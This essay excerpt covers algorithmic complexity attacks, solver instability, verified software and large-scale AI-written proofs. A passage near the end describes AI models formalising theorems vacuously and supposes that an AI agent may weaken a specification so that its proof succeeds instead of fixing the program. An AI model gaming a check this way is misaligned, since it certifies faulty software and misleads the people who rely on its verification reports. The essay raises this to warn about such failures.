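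A programmer can also choose an algorithm with a better worst case, as *Avoid Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* recommends. Quicksort normally sorts n items in about n log n steps but can take about n². For a million items, that is roughly 20 million steps normally and a trillion at worst. Other sorting methods never take more than about n log n steps.

Developers were slow to act on the warning in Crosby and Wallach's 2003 paper. In 2011, Alexander Klink and Julian Wälde showed that the same attack worked against web applications written in PHP, Java, Python and several other languages.

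### Slow regular expressions

A regular expression is a pattern that describes text. For example, `a+b` matches one or more a's followed by a b. Many programs match patterns by backtracking, which means they try one way to fit the text to the pattern and, if it fails, go back and try another.

The pattern `(a+)+b` matches one or more groups, each made of one or more a's, and then a b. A text of 30 a's with no b doesn't match, but a simple backtracking program will try every way of dividing the a's into groups before rejecting the text. Each of the 29 gaps between letters may or may not separate two groups, so there are 2^29 divisions, or more than 500 million. Each additional a doubles the number. If a website checks visitors' input against such a pattern, one short message can keep a processor busy for a long time.

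The best-known failure of this kind involved no attacker. On 2 July 2019, a new regular expression disrupted websites around the world for 27 minutes by overloading Cloudflare, a company that relays and protects web traffic. Graham-Cumming (2019) explains in *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* that the expression belonged to a firewall rule for detecting malicious requests. Its critical part amounts to `.*.*=.*`, which means any text, any text again, an equals sign, and then any text. The first two parts can split the text before the equals sign in many ways, and the firewall tried them one after another.

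Graham-Cumming counted the steps needed to match "x=" followed by different numbers of x's:

| x's after the equals sign | Steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23 |
| 2 | 33 |
| 3 | 45 |
| 20 | 555 |

These counts fit the formula n² + 7n + 15 exactly, so the growth is quadratic, not exponential. Text without an equals sign takes more steps, because the program also tries every starting position. Twenty x's took 4,067 steps. In 20 characters, there are 1,771 ways to choose a starting position and the two stretches of text that follow it. In 2,000 characters there are more than 1.3 billion, so an algorithm can be far too slow even when it runs in polynomial time.

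The rule went live at 13:42 UTC and reached Cloudflare's whole network within seconds. It was supposed to observe traffic without blocking any, but servers still had to run it. Processors that handled web traffic reached nearly 100% use, and Cloudflare lost about 80% of its traffic. Engineers struggled to reach their control panel, which depended on the failing network. At 14:07 one of them switched off the firewall worldwide, and two minutes later traffic was back to normal.

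Graham-Cumming lists eleven causes, and most of them concern how Cloudflare worked rather than the pattern. Weeks earlier, engineers had accidentally removed a safeguard against excessive processor use while trying to make the firewall more efficient. The tests checked which requests each rule blocked, but not how long the rule took to run. The release procedure let engineers deploy firewall rules worldwide in one step, because new threats sometimes require a quick response.

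Cloudflare restored the safeguard, inspected all 3,868 rules and planned to move to software with guaranteed running time. Such software uses a method that Ken Thompson published in 1968. It reads each character once and lists every place in the pattern that the text so far could have reached. The pattern `.*.*=.*` has only five such places, so the work per character stays small however long the text is. But this software usually doesn't support backreferences, which require one part of the text to repeat an earlier part. Matching patterns with backreferences is NP-complete.

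### Running code from strangers

Linux has a facility called eBPF that lets users load small programs into its kernel, the core of the operating system, for tasks such as inspecting network packets. An endless loop or a stray memory access in the kernel could crash the whole machine, so a verifier checks every program before it runs, as *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) describes. The kernel rejects any program that the verifier can't show to be safe.

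The verifier follows the possible paths through the program and tracks the range of values that each register can hold, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier*. This is a form of abstract interpretation, so it rejects some safe programs. Suppose a program reads from a table with five entries, numbered 0 to 4:

```
i = (x * x) mod 8
read table[i]
```

A square divided by 8 always leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 4, so the program never reads outside the table. But the verifier, using a range for i, can only establish that i lies between 0 and 7, so it would reject the program. The programmer can add a line that stops the program if i is greater than 4. That condition will never be met, but the added line lets the verifier prove that the read is safe.

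The verifier also limits how much work it does. *bpf design QA* gives a limit of one million instructions explored per analysis, and 4,096 instructions for programs from users without special privileges. *Did you know? eBPF program size limit* (2023) explains that a program can use the full million only if it never branches. After a branch, the verifier may have to check the instructions that follow once for each path. Twenty branches in a row can create about a million paths, although the verifier skips a path when it reaches a state it has already checked. Most eBPF programs are small enough to pass, but the developers of Cilium, a large networking project, regularly have to adjust their code to satisfy the verifier.

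For several years the verifier rejected every loop. Since 2019 it has accepted loops that it can follow to the end within its limits. The verifier always finishes, so undecidability never prevents the kernel from getting an answer. As in languages where accepted functions must terminate, the burden falls on programmers, who have to write code that the verifier can follow.

Ethereum, a blockchain on which anyone can publish programs, limits how much computation each run can use instead of trying to predict whether the program halts. Each instruction costs an amount of "gas", and whoever starts a program pays for the gas and sets a limit. In the original price list, an addition cost 3 units and storing a new value cost 20,000. If the gas runs out, as it always does in an endless loop, the network stops the program, undoes its changes and keeps the fee.

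The kernel can't easily copy this approach. If a payment program stops halfway, Ethereum can restore the earlier balances, but a kernel program may by then have changed data that other parts of the system are using, and undoing those changes is harder.

Charging for each step works only if the price matches the work the step takes. In 2016 an instruction for looking up the size of another program was priced at only 20 units of gas, although it made computers read from disk. Attackers used it tens of thousands of times in each block of transactions, which slowed the network badly until Ethereum's developers raised the price to 700. A gas limit can also stop a useful program. The same year, a game called GovernMental couldn't pay out a jackpot of about 1,100 ether. Its program would eventually have halted, but clearing the list of players needed more gas than a whole block allowed.

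### Input formats that are too expressive

Attackers usually reach a program through its input, so the input format affects security. In *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011) argue that designers should treat a program's valid inputs as a formal language and keep that language as simple as possible, an approach called language-theoretic security.

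The argument relies on a ranking of languages by how powerful a machine must be to recognise them. Regular languages need only a fixed, finite memory. Context-free languages allow nested structures, such as brackets inside brackets, and need a stack to keep track of the nesting. More expressive languages need still more powerful machines, and for the most general class no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary input is valid. Programmers who have to validate a format in that class will write checks that only approximate the real rule, and an attacker can look for inputs that the checks get wrong.

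A second problem arises when two programs read the same message. Each uses a parser, the part of a program that works out a message's structure. An algorithm can decide whether two grammars describe the same language if the languages are regular, or if they are context-free and a machine can read them without guessing. For more expressive classes, the question is undecidable. Sassaman and colleagues conclude that nobody can reliably check that two parsers for a complicated format agree.

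Such disagreements have caused serious flaws in the certificates that web browsers use to check a site's identity. Dan Kaminsky, Patterson and Sassaman found that if a certificate listed several names, the OpenSSL library returned only the first, Internet Explorer accepted some of the others, and Firefox could accept a wildcard that stood for every name. An attacker could also put a null character, which many programs treat as the end of a text, in the middle of a name. Some software read the attacker's own domain at the end of the name, while browsers stopped at the null character and read only a bank's address before it. A certificate authority that read the name as the attacker's domain could issue a certificate that let the attacker pose as the bank.

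Network monitors have had the same weakness. In 1998 Thomas Ptacek and Timothy Newsham showed that an attacker could break up a message so that a monitor and the target computer put it back together differently. The monitor then registered harmless traffic while the attack went through.

Undecidability probably wasn't the main cause of these flaws. The certificate parsers disagreed about simple matters, such as whether a null character ends a name, and the researchers found this by comparing the parsers' output. Handwritten parsers for an awkward standard could disagree in this way even if equivalence were decidable. *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, by Momot, Bratus and colleagues, later attributed such mismatches to avoidable weaknesses in software development. Undecidability does mean that no tool can confirm, for every pair of parsers, that no disagreements remain.

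Sassaman and colleagues also overstate the problem with SQL, a language for querying databases. They write that validating SQL became hopeless once it gained recursive queries and could express any computation. Predicting what a query will do is undecidable, but checking whether it is correctly written is still easy, as it is for a Python program.

Their practical advice doesn't depend on this claim. They recommend that an application that accepts queries from users define the small part of SQL it needs and generate a parser for that part. They also recommend formats such as JSON, which allows nesting but little else. They criticise the old internet principle that programs should be liberal in what they accept, because each program then tolerates slightly different errors.

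### Proofs that break after harmless edits

Engineers who verify software meet undecidability more directly, because many verifiers pass their formulas to an SMT solver. This is a SAT solver extended to handle numbers, arrays and statements such as "for every x". The resulting logic is undecidable in general, so the solver relies on rules of thumb and may return "unknown" or run out of time.

A solver's answer can also depend on details that don't affect whether a formula is true. In *Mariposa*, Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2023) measured this on 17,043 formulas from six verification projects. They made 180 variants of each formula by renaming symbols, reordering statements or changing the solver's random seed. They called a formula unstable if the solver could prove roughly between 5% and 95% of its variants within a minute.

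With the newest version of the solver Z3, 2.6% of the formulas were unstable, and in one project 5.0% were. These rates are enough to cause trouble in a large project, where renaming a variable can break a proof that somebody else wrote. The rate during development is probably higher, since Zhou and colleagues tested finished projects whose developers had already fixed the worst cases. Giving the solver more time helped little, as many formulas were still unstable with a limit of two and a half minutes.

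Upgrading the solver sometimes made stable formulas unstable. This happened to 285 formulas between two versions of Z3. Zhou and colleagues traced two-thirds of these to two small edits that changed how Z3 sorts the parts of an "or" statement.

To see how the order can matter, consider these three statements from Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues (2026), in *A Deeper Look at Depth*:

```
for every x:  f(x + 1) > f(x)
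f(0) > 0
f(3) < 0
```

The solver applies the first statement with x = 0, 1 and 2 and finds that f(3) is greater than f(0), which contradicts the last line. Without the last line, there would be no contradiction, and the solver could keep applying the first statement forever. Leino and Pit-Claudel, in *Trigger Selection Strategies to Stabilize Program Verifiers*, call this a matching loop and identify it as an important cause of instability. Verifiers therefore limit the depth of such chains of applications.

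Suppose the limit is 3, and a second statement leads directly from f(0) to f(2) but counts as three steps because it produces more terms. The solver can reach f(2) at depth 2 by using the first statement twice, or at depth 3 by using the second. At depth 2, it can take one more step to f(3) and finish the proof, but at depth 3 it has reached the limit and returns "unknown". In older versions of Z3, the recorded depth could depend on which route the solver explored first.

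Cebeci and colleagues changed Z3 to keep the smallest depth it has found. On 5,500 variants of 55 troublesome formulas, the change reduced the number of "unknown" answers from 489 to 29. Timeouts hardly changed, falling from 1,813 to 1,779, so the change repaired only one kind of instability. *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification* (October 2026) studied 60,000 formulas and found that instability is still significant.

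### Is undecidability to blame?

The Mariposa study offers some evidence that using an undecidable logic contributes to instability. Two teams had verified versions of Komodo, a program that isolates protected software from the rest of the system. One used Dafny, a verification language that often produces undecidable formulas, and the other stayed within a decidable logic. On comparable features, 4.27% of the first team's formulas were unstable, compared with 0.52% of the second team's. But the second figure represents only four formulas, and Zhou and colleagues caution that other differences between the projects could explain the gap.

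Another project in the study, a compiler called vWasm, was almost perfectly stable even though its developers didn't restrict it to a decidable logic. To achieve this, they turned off the solver's methods for multiplying variables, used few "for every" statements and chose by hand when the solver should apply them. In *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification*, Zhou and colleagues attribute 78% of the instability in existing collections to facts in the formula that the proof doesn't need.

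In *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability*, Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues propose that most instability comes from ordinary engineering faults. They investigated 11 unstable formulas and found a fixable cause for each. Six were due to bugs in Z3, two to unsuitable settings, and three to a mismatch between what users expected and how the solver was designed to work. In one case, a proof had to double a number 64 times, but the depth limit allowed only 32. The solver sometimes succeeded anyway because it could reuse steps from another part of the proof.

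Some of these formulas belonged to decidable logics. One involved only four 32-bit numbers, yet changing a redundant statement greatly affected how long Z3 took. So a decidable logic doesn't guarantee stability. The evidence for the conjecture is limited, though, because Cebeci and colleagues didn't select the 11 cases systematically, and each one took several days of expert work. Undecidability forces solvers to set limits such as a maximum depth, but it doesn't prevent them from applying those limits consistently.

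### Moving a proof into a decidable logic

Developers can sometimes avoid the undecidable part. Padon, Losa and colleagues did this in *Paxos Made EPR* (2017) for Paxos, a family of protocols that lets unreliable computers agree on a single value. They report that the undecidability of the solver's task was a major hurdle in the earlier IronFleet project, which also verified a protocol of this kind.

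To prove such a protocol safe, we look for an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step. We propose one, and a solver searches for a step that makes it false. The solver can't list every state because the number of computers and messages is unlimited.

Padon and colleagues used a logic called EPR, in which the solver has to consider only finitely many objects. In its basic form, every formula begins with "there exist" and continues with "for all", as in "there exist a and b such that for all x and y ...". The solver names a and b, then substitutes them for x and y in every combination, here four, which produces an ordinary SAT problem. If the invariant fails, the solver can show a finite counterexample.

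The danger is a cycle, which can arise if one formula requires that for every round there exists a node (a participating computer), and another that for every node there exists a round. A round then leads to a node, which may lead to a new round, and so on forever. If there are no such cycles, the process stops and the logic remains decidable, even when some formulas put "there exists" after "for all".

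The natural description of Paxos contains cycles. One condition is that for every node in a majority, there exists a message in which that node joined the current round. Padon and colleagues replaced "there exists a message" with a stored table of which nodes have joined which rounds, so the condition becomes a simple lookup.

Their first attempt failed because the solver found a counterexample with a single node, which the table showed as having joined a round even though no matching message existed. Adding the table's full definition to the invariant would have brought back the cycle, so they rewrote one step of the protocol to use the nodes' votes directly, proved that this made no difference, and added two simpler facts about the table. All these checks stayed within the decidable logic.

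They also replaced numbers with an ordering, and majorities with sets, any two of which share a member. These simpler properties were enough for the proof. The same changes, with small adjustments, worked for five variants of Paxos. For three of them, this was the first computer-checked safety proof.

The method leaves people the hardest work, which is finding the invariant and deciding how to rewrite the protocol. No algorithm can do this for every protocol, because even the restricted language can describe any computation. The proofs cover the design of Paxos, not the code that companies run. Because the check is decidable, the solver's search always ends, but it can still take exponential time.

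### Type checkers that might never finish

The compilers that programmers use every day also face problems that are undecidable or exponential in theory, mostly without anyone noticing. A type checker determines whether a program uses its data consistently, so that it doesn't try to divide a word by a number, for instance. In OCaml and related languages, the compiler works out the types by itself. Researchers proved around 1990 that this takes exponential time in the worst case, and the bad programs are short:

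```
x0 = a function that returns its input
x1 = (x0, x0)
x2 = (x1, x1)
```

Each copy of the function can have its own type, so the description of the type doubles with every line. After 30 lines it would have more than a billion parts. Programmers rarely write code like this, and the compilers are fast in normal use.

Todd Veldhuizen showed in 2003 that C++ templates, which generate code during compilation, can carry out any computation. Whether a C++ program compiles is therefore undecidable if nothing limits the templates. Real compilers do limit them. GCC, for example, stops by default when templates are nested 900 deep. Radu Grigore proved in 2017 that type checking in Java is also undecidable, after programmers had been using its generic types for over a decade.

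Swift is a partial exception, because its users do run into slow type checking. An operator such as `+` has many versions for different types of data, and the compiler has to find a combination that fits the whole expression. If there were 30 versions, an expression with five plus signs would have about 24 million combinations. The compiler discards most of them early, but it sometimes reports that it couldn't check the types in a single line of ordinary arithmetic in reasonable time. The programmer then splits the line in two or states one of the types explicitly.

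Such simple repairs are possible because the programmer wants the program to compile and can change it. A website that compiles code from strangers can't count on this, so it needs a time limit.

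## What goes wrong in software that has been proved correct?

Verified software fails mostly in places its proof doesn't cover. The specification may omit something users need, the proof may depend on a false assumption about the machine, or the bug may be in an unverified part of the system. These failures don't follow from any impossibility theorem, and they would still happen if an algorithm could decide every property of every program.

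### A verified kernel and a verified compiler

The best-known verified programs are the operating-system kernel seL4 and the C compiler CompCert. seL4 is a microkernel, which does only the work that an operating system can't safely leave to ordinary programs, such as keeping their memory separate. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that seL4's C code behaves only in ways its specification allows. The code had about 8,700 lines and the proof about 200,000. The proof implies that the kernel never overruns a buffer and that every call to it eventually returns.

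Writing the kernel took about two person-years. Proving it correct took about 20, roughly half of which went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. The proof assumed the correctness of the C compiler, the hardware, about 1,200 lines of boot code, some assembly code and the management of the processor's caches. In 2013 Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Klein removed the assumption about the compiler for one type of processor by proving that the compiled kernel matches the C code.

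Xavier Leroy and colleagues wrote the C compiler CompCert in Coq and proved that the assembly code it produces does only what the source program allows. The guarantee applies only if the C language defines what the source program does. If the program reads past the end of an array, for example, the language allows anything to happen, so the theorem guarantees nothing. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Verification Part 3*, the first proof took six person-years. The essay also lists what users still have to trust without verification: Coq's translation of the compiler into the language OCaml, the OCaml compiler and, in most cases, the operating system and processor underneath.

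### Where the bugs were

In 2011 Xuejun Yang, John Regehr and colleagues published a test of C compilers. They compiled randomly generated programs with several compilers and compared the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 new bugs, most of them in the widely used compilers GCC and LLVM. They tested CompCert for about six years of processor time and found no wrong code that came from its verified part.

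They did find bugs outside that part. Six were in the front end, which prepares the source code and was unverified at the time. One of these made CompCert compare signed numbers as if they were unsigned, so that −1 counted as a huge positive number. Leroy later extended the proof to cover such conversions. Two other bugs came from CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor, which left out the 16-bit limit on one instruction field. The proof was valid for the processor as described, but CompCert sometimes produced instructions that the real processor didn't have.

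Pedro Fonseca and colleagues looked for bugs in three verified distributed systems in 2017 and found 16. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, three were in specifications, and two were in the tools that ran the verification. One server could lose data if it crashed while updating its saved state. In another system, the build tool could treat a crash of the prover as a successful proof. The researchers found no bugs in the verified protocols.

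We can't tell from these counts how many bugs remain, since the counts depend on where people looked and for how long. But both groups' methods found bugs in the unverified parts of the same systems, so it is significant that they found none in the verified code.

The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a similar, more recent case. Testing a verified implementation of the compression format zlib with many random inputs exposed a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the unverified support code that compiled Lean programs rely on.

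False assumptions about the machine can survive for decades. In the 1980s Jon Bentley published a binary search with an informal proof of correctness. The program finds the middle of a range like this:

```
mid = (low + high) / 2
```

This is right for mathematical integers. With signed 32-bit numbers, if `low` is 1.2 billion and `high` is 1.5 billion, the sum is too large and wraps around to about −1.6 billion. The program then tries to read an array entry at a negative index. Joshua Bloch reported in 2006 that Java's standard library had contained this bug for about nine years. A verifier that modelled 32-bit arithmetic would have found it.

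Some assumptions concern the hardware. In 2018 researchers announced Meltdown, a flaw in many Intel processors that let ordinary programs read the kernel's memory. The seL4 proofs assumed a processor that protects this memory, so they couldn't have revealed the flaw. seL4's developers had to change the kernel for the affected processors.

A specification can also be correct but incomplete, and so miss an attack. In 2005 researchers proved that the procedure by which a device joins a protected Wi-Fi network keeps the encryption key secret. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could make the device install the same key twice. This reset a counter whose values must never repeat, which let the attacker decrypt messages. The key stayed secret, as the proof guaranteed, but the proof didn't cover when the device installs it.

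Similarly, cryptographers who had specified only a program's output had no reason to mention its running time until Paul Kocher showed in the 1990s that an attacker can use it to work out keys. *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Verification Part 3* concludes that developers can add the missing property to the specification and prove it, and that the problem won't return as long as they maintain the proofs. This fairly describes what happened with CompCert's front end, but developers usually learn which property was missing only after somebody has found the problem.

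### Does anyone need to read the proof?

Critics had raised more general objections to verification long before these projects. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that mathematicians believe a theorem only after colleagues have read the proof, explained it in their own words, generalised it and used the result elsewhere. Even then, mistakes get through. For eleven years, mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's faulty proof that four colours are enough for any map.

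They thought program proofs were too long and boring ever to get this treatment. Nobody would run into a friend's office to show off 20,000 lines of routine deductions, so programmers would have to believe such proofs blindly or not at all.

The usual reply is that a small, trusted program can check a formal proof, so people only have to read the statement it proves, along with the definitions and assumptions. This answers the objection, but only for the proof itself. De Millo and colleagues had considered automatic verifiers, but predicted that one would never output "VERIFIED" for a real program. seL4 and CompCert show that this prediction was wrong.

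They also argued that specifications change too fast, and that there was no reason to expect a proof to hold after even a one-line edit. The record is mixed. Klein's team added a kernel call that combines several existing ones, and the new call took a day to write and less than a week to prove correct. Another change affected less than 5% of the code, but so many other parts depended on it that repairing the proof took about a person-year.

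Two of their objections concern the specification, and a proof checker doesn't help with either. First, a formal proof can't show that a specification captures what people want from a program, because what they want is informal. Second, if developers keep adjusting both the program and its specification until the two match, the match is weaker evidence than if they had written them independently.

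De Millo and colleagues also warned of a "Titanic effect", in which designers who believe a system can't fail remove the features that would limit the damage if it did. They quoted the designers of Euclid, a language intended for verified programs, who made no special provision for handling errors because verified programs shouldn't have any. This danger is real, but it comes from misunderstanding what a proof covers. It is a reason to keep backups and error handling in verified systems.

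### Can a proof apply to a physical machine?

In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that proofs about programs concern abstract machines. If we define a machine by axioms, we can prove what a program will do on it. Observation can support the claim that a physical computer behaves like that machine, but no proof can settle it. Fetzer compared this to the difference between pure and applied mathematics, and concluded that nobody can prove that a running system will work.

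Ten computer scientists wrote to the journal to protest the paper's publication. The paper's conclusion is true, but it applies to all of engineering. An engineer who calculates the load on a bridge also assumes that the steel has a certain strength, and the calculation is still useful.

Reiner Hähnle, who works on verifying Java programs, distinguishes between a program, which is an abstract object with a precise meaning, and code, which a machine runs. A proof about a program is conclusive, but how far it applies to the running code depends on compilers and hardware. Engineers can study and strengthen each link between the program and the machine separately, as Sewell and colleagues did when they verified the compiled seL4 kernel. The last link, between a description of the processor and the silicon, will always need testing.

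### From a proof to a failure rate

Fetzer's argument leaves open the practical question of how much confidence a proof should give. Regulators need an answer because they state safety requirements as probabilities. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) explains where a typical requirement for aircraft comes from. A fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years flies about 10^7 hours. If there are 100 possible catastrophic failures and none should happen in the life of the fleet, each may have a probability of at most about 10^−9 per hour.

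Testing can't establish such a low rate. It can establish rates down to about 10^−4, but Rushby cites a calculation that a suitable test for the aircraft requirement could take 114,000 years. A proof doesn't provide a rate either, because it is only valid or invalid.

Rushby connects the two with an idea from Bev Littlewood, that software may be "possibly perfect". Perfect software never fails, however long it runs. We can then split the probability of failure into two parts:

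P(fails) = P(fails | perfect) × P(perfect) + P(fails | imperfect) × P(imperfect)

Perfect software never fails, so P(fails) = P(fails | imperfect) × P(imperfect). Since P(fails | imperfect) is at most 1, P(fails) is no greater than P(imperfect). If an assessor who has examined the proof and its assumptions gives the software a 1 in 10,000 chance of being imperfect, the chance that it fails when needed is at most 1 in 10,000.

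The idea is more useful when a simple verified program monitors a complex one. We can't normally multiply the failure rates of two programs, because an input that is hard for one is often hard for the other. But whether the monitor is perfect doesn't depend on the input. Littlewood and Rushby therefore show that we can multiply the main program's failure rate by the monitor's probability of being imperfect. If both are 10^−4, the combined system's probability of failure is at most 10^−8.

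Rushby divides the probability that the monitor is imperfect among three causes. The most likely is a mistake in formalising the requirements or assumptions, followed by gaps in what the proof covers. Bugs in the prover are the least likely, with a probability of about 10^−5. Rushby bases this ranking on personal experience, and the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found only partly match it. Verification tools caused the fewest bugs, as in Rushby's ranking, but gaps in coverage caused eleven and faulty specifications only three.

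The numbers are harder to defend because they are an assessor's degrees of belief, and nobody can count how many of 10,000 similar proofs turned out to have a wrong specification. Rushby also leaves mistaken requirements out of the calculation because they would call the whole system's safety case into question, though he says they appear to be the main source of failure in safety-critical systems. The calculation is therefore best at showing where more checking would help, and its result depends on the requirements being correct.

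### Proofs written by AI

When a proof took 20 person-years, few projects could undertake one. AI has greatly reduced the labor required. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, written when the coding agent Claude Code was new, reported the surprising finding that the agent could complete many complex proof steps, though it still needed a human "project manager". Results also varied. Fiducia's *I Spent $3,000 on Claude Trying to Prove a Theorem* describes four failed attempts at one part of a proof about the language Rust. A student then finished all the remaining cases in two days.

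In October 2026 Anthropic and the verification company Theorem published proofs on a much larger scale, described in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. They started from Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which fuzzes open-source libraries, running them on huge numbers of generated inputs to look for crashes. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a small program that passes the input to the library. For 239 entry points in 123 libraries, Claude proved that no input under 64 megabytes causes a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.

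The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of fuzzing could cover them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each proof shows that the program exits normally. A program has to stop to exit, so each proof also settles a halting question for all these inputs. The work took a few weeks.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs have about 180 million lines. A program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof. Nobody will read them all, but the kernel of Rocq (formerly Coq) has checked them. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

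The guarantees assume that each program is compiled for a RISC-V processor, runs in a single thread with a fixed amount of memory, and includes all the library code it needs. Most desktop computers and phones use other types of processor. The proofs also rely on a mathematical model of Linux. A library could therefore still crash in an application that uses several threads or calls a function that the fuzz test doesn't reach. Some of the proofs apply only to versions that Claude had repaired. The figure of 239 counts only successes, and Anthropic also published specifications for further entry points that it couldn't prove.

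Proving that a program doesn't crash is a much weaker result than the seL4 proof, which covers everything the kernel does. Claude did prove more than the absence of crashes in one case, showing that the Linux kernel's version of zlib conforms to the published standard.

Other groups have obtained similar results. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof covering a complete Linux program for x86, the type of processor in most desktop computers and servers. Proofs about compiled programs don't depend on the compiler being correct, and the same description of the processor works for every programming language. In November, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) announced that Google DeepMind's AI agents had verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal down to machine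 instructions. The proof has more than three million lines of Lean. *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives a figure of 6.5 million lines and notes that the proof covers a small test program for one-to-one messaging, not Signal's whole library.

Proving software correct can expose bugs that AI models miss when they only read the code. Category Labs, which works on the Monad blockchain, reports that verifying critical parts of Monad exposed bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had overlooked.

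### The gap between specification and intention

Making proofs easier to produce doesn't make it easier to know what to prove. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe what can go wrong when an AI model writes both the specification and the proof. They work for a company that sells verification, but they base their argument largely on other people's tests.

The proof may be about a different program. If an AI model rewrites the source code in a language suited to proofs, it may leave out an error case or change a detail. Researchers asked Claude for a formal description of the method that Etcd, a database, uses to keep its copies in agreement. Claude essentially reproduced the description in the original paper on that method, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Descriptions by leading models scored almost 100% for correct syntax but only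 about 46% for matching the real system.

A mechanical translator reduces this risk. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) uses one to convert cryptographic code from Rust to Lean, takes the mathematical definitions from existing libraries, and leaves only the proofs to AI. The translator can have bugs too, but fixing a bug corrects every later translation.

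The theorem itself may also be too weak, or true for a useless reason. Tolmach and Klaus describe a case where researchers asked a model to formalise a deliberately false claim, that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the right answer is 45). The model made x a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the condition is never met and the false claim becomes provable. A proof checker would rightly accept the proof. In another test, Lean accepted 89.5% of an AI agent's formal statements, but only 60.5% expressed what the original text meant.

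The same thing can happen with software. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. An AI agent whose only goal is a successful proof has a reason to weaken the specification like this instead of fixing the program. De Millo and colleagues worried about this situation, in which the program and its specification are no longer independent.

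Proofs that a program won't crash avoid much of this problem, because nearly everyone agrees that it shouldn't. But they don't cover logic bugs, in which software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should work. A shop's program that refunds the same order twice may never crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) points out that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automatic tools detect. Somebody would have to write the rules down before a proof could rule these bugs out.

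People can test a specification before relying on it. Rushby recommends trying to prove statements that ought to follow from it, and checking that statements that ought to be false have counterexamples. For the sorting program, one could try to prove that the output always has as many items as the input, and returning an empty list would be a counterexample. Tolmach and Klaus suggest running the formal model and the real program on the same inputs and comparing the results. Both methods can expose mistakes, but they can't show that none are left.

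Careful review by people is harder to scale. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, points out that CompCert and seL4 still had bugs even though other experts reviewed them and built further systems on them. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand, so most of it won't get this attention. Specifications now get too little of the social process that De Millo and colleagues thought proofs needed.

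Keles therefore wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and to state which properties they have proved and what they assumed. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, similarly argues for documenting precisely what verified cryptographic libraries guarantee. The Ethereum Foundation does this on a page about SP1, a system that produces evidence that a computation was carried out correctly. According to the page, the proofs cover a number of SP1's components, and users must also trust the tools that translated the code and the processor's specification into Lean.

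Even an accurate list of guarantees covers only part of what an organisation depends on. In April 2026 thieves took $292 million from KelpDAO, a cryptocurrency project. According to Runtime Verification, every audited component on the blockchain worked as specified, and the attackers got in through the systems used to operate it. Those components had been audited rather than proved correct, but a proof wouldn't have prevented the theft.

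## How can one tell whether an impossibility theorem bears on a project?

An impossibility theorem bears on a project if it rules out something the project needs. People often mistakenly compare the project with a loose summary, such as "nobody can verify software", instead of the theorem's exact statement. A theoretical pitfall is a failure that a theorem shows must occur on some input, but that does not occur on any input in actual use. A practical pitfall is a failure that occurs on programs and inputs in actual use, whether or not a theorem implies it. For example, a termination prover's failure on Turing's contrary program is a theoretical pitfall, while its failure on a program that uses an ordinary linked list can be a practical one. Six questions help to distinguish the two.

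### Six questions

Whether an impossibility theorem bears on a project depends on whether the project must handle every program or only the one being built. Suppose one company wants to prove that its payroll program always finishes, and another wants to sell a tool that decides whether any program a customer submits always finishes. Turing's theorem rules out the second company's tool. It implies nothing about the payroll program, because it shows only that each verifier fails on some program.

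How much an impossibility theorem affects a project depends partly on whether "unknown" is an acceptable answer. Many languages check, before each access to an array, that the position lies inside it. A compiler can drop the check if it proves that the position is always valid. Whether the position is always valid is undecidable in general, but a compiler that can't prove it keeps the check, and the program runs slightly slower. "Unknown" is much worse for two banks that must agree on whether a transfer went through, since neither can safely use the money.

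It also matters who chooses the inputs. Finding versions of software libraries that work together is NP-complete, yet the tools that do it usually finish in seconds because developers want their libraries to be compatible. A public website that ran such a tool on any list of libraries a visitor uploaded could receive a list designed to make it run for a very long time.

Whether a theorem bears on a project depends partly on the input size at which the result begins to hold. Many theorems only describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. An engineer can ignore OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm, for example, because it does no better than exhaustive search below 2^131,071 variables and clauses. Other results hold even for small inputs. Five items can be in 120 orders, and in the worst case a comparison of two items rules out at most half of the orders that remain. Six comparisons can distinguish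 only 64 orders, so any method that sorts by comparing items sometimes needs at least seven.

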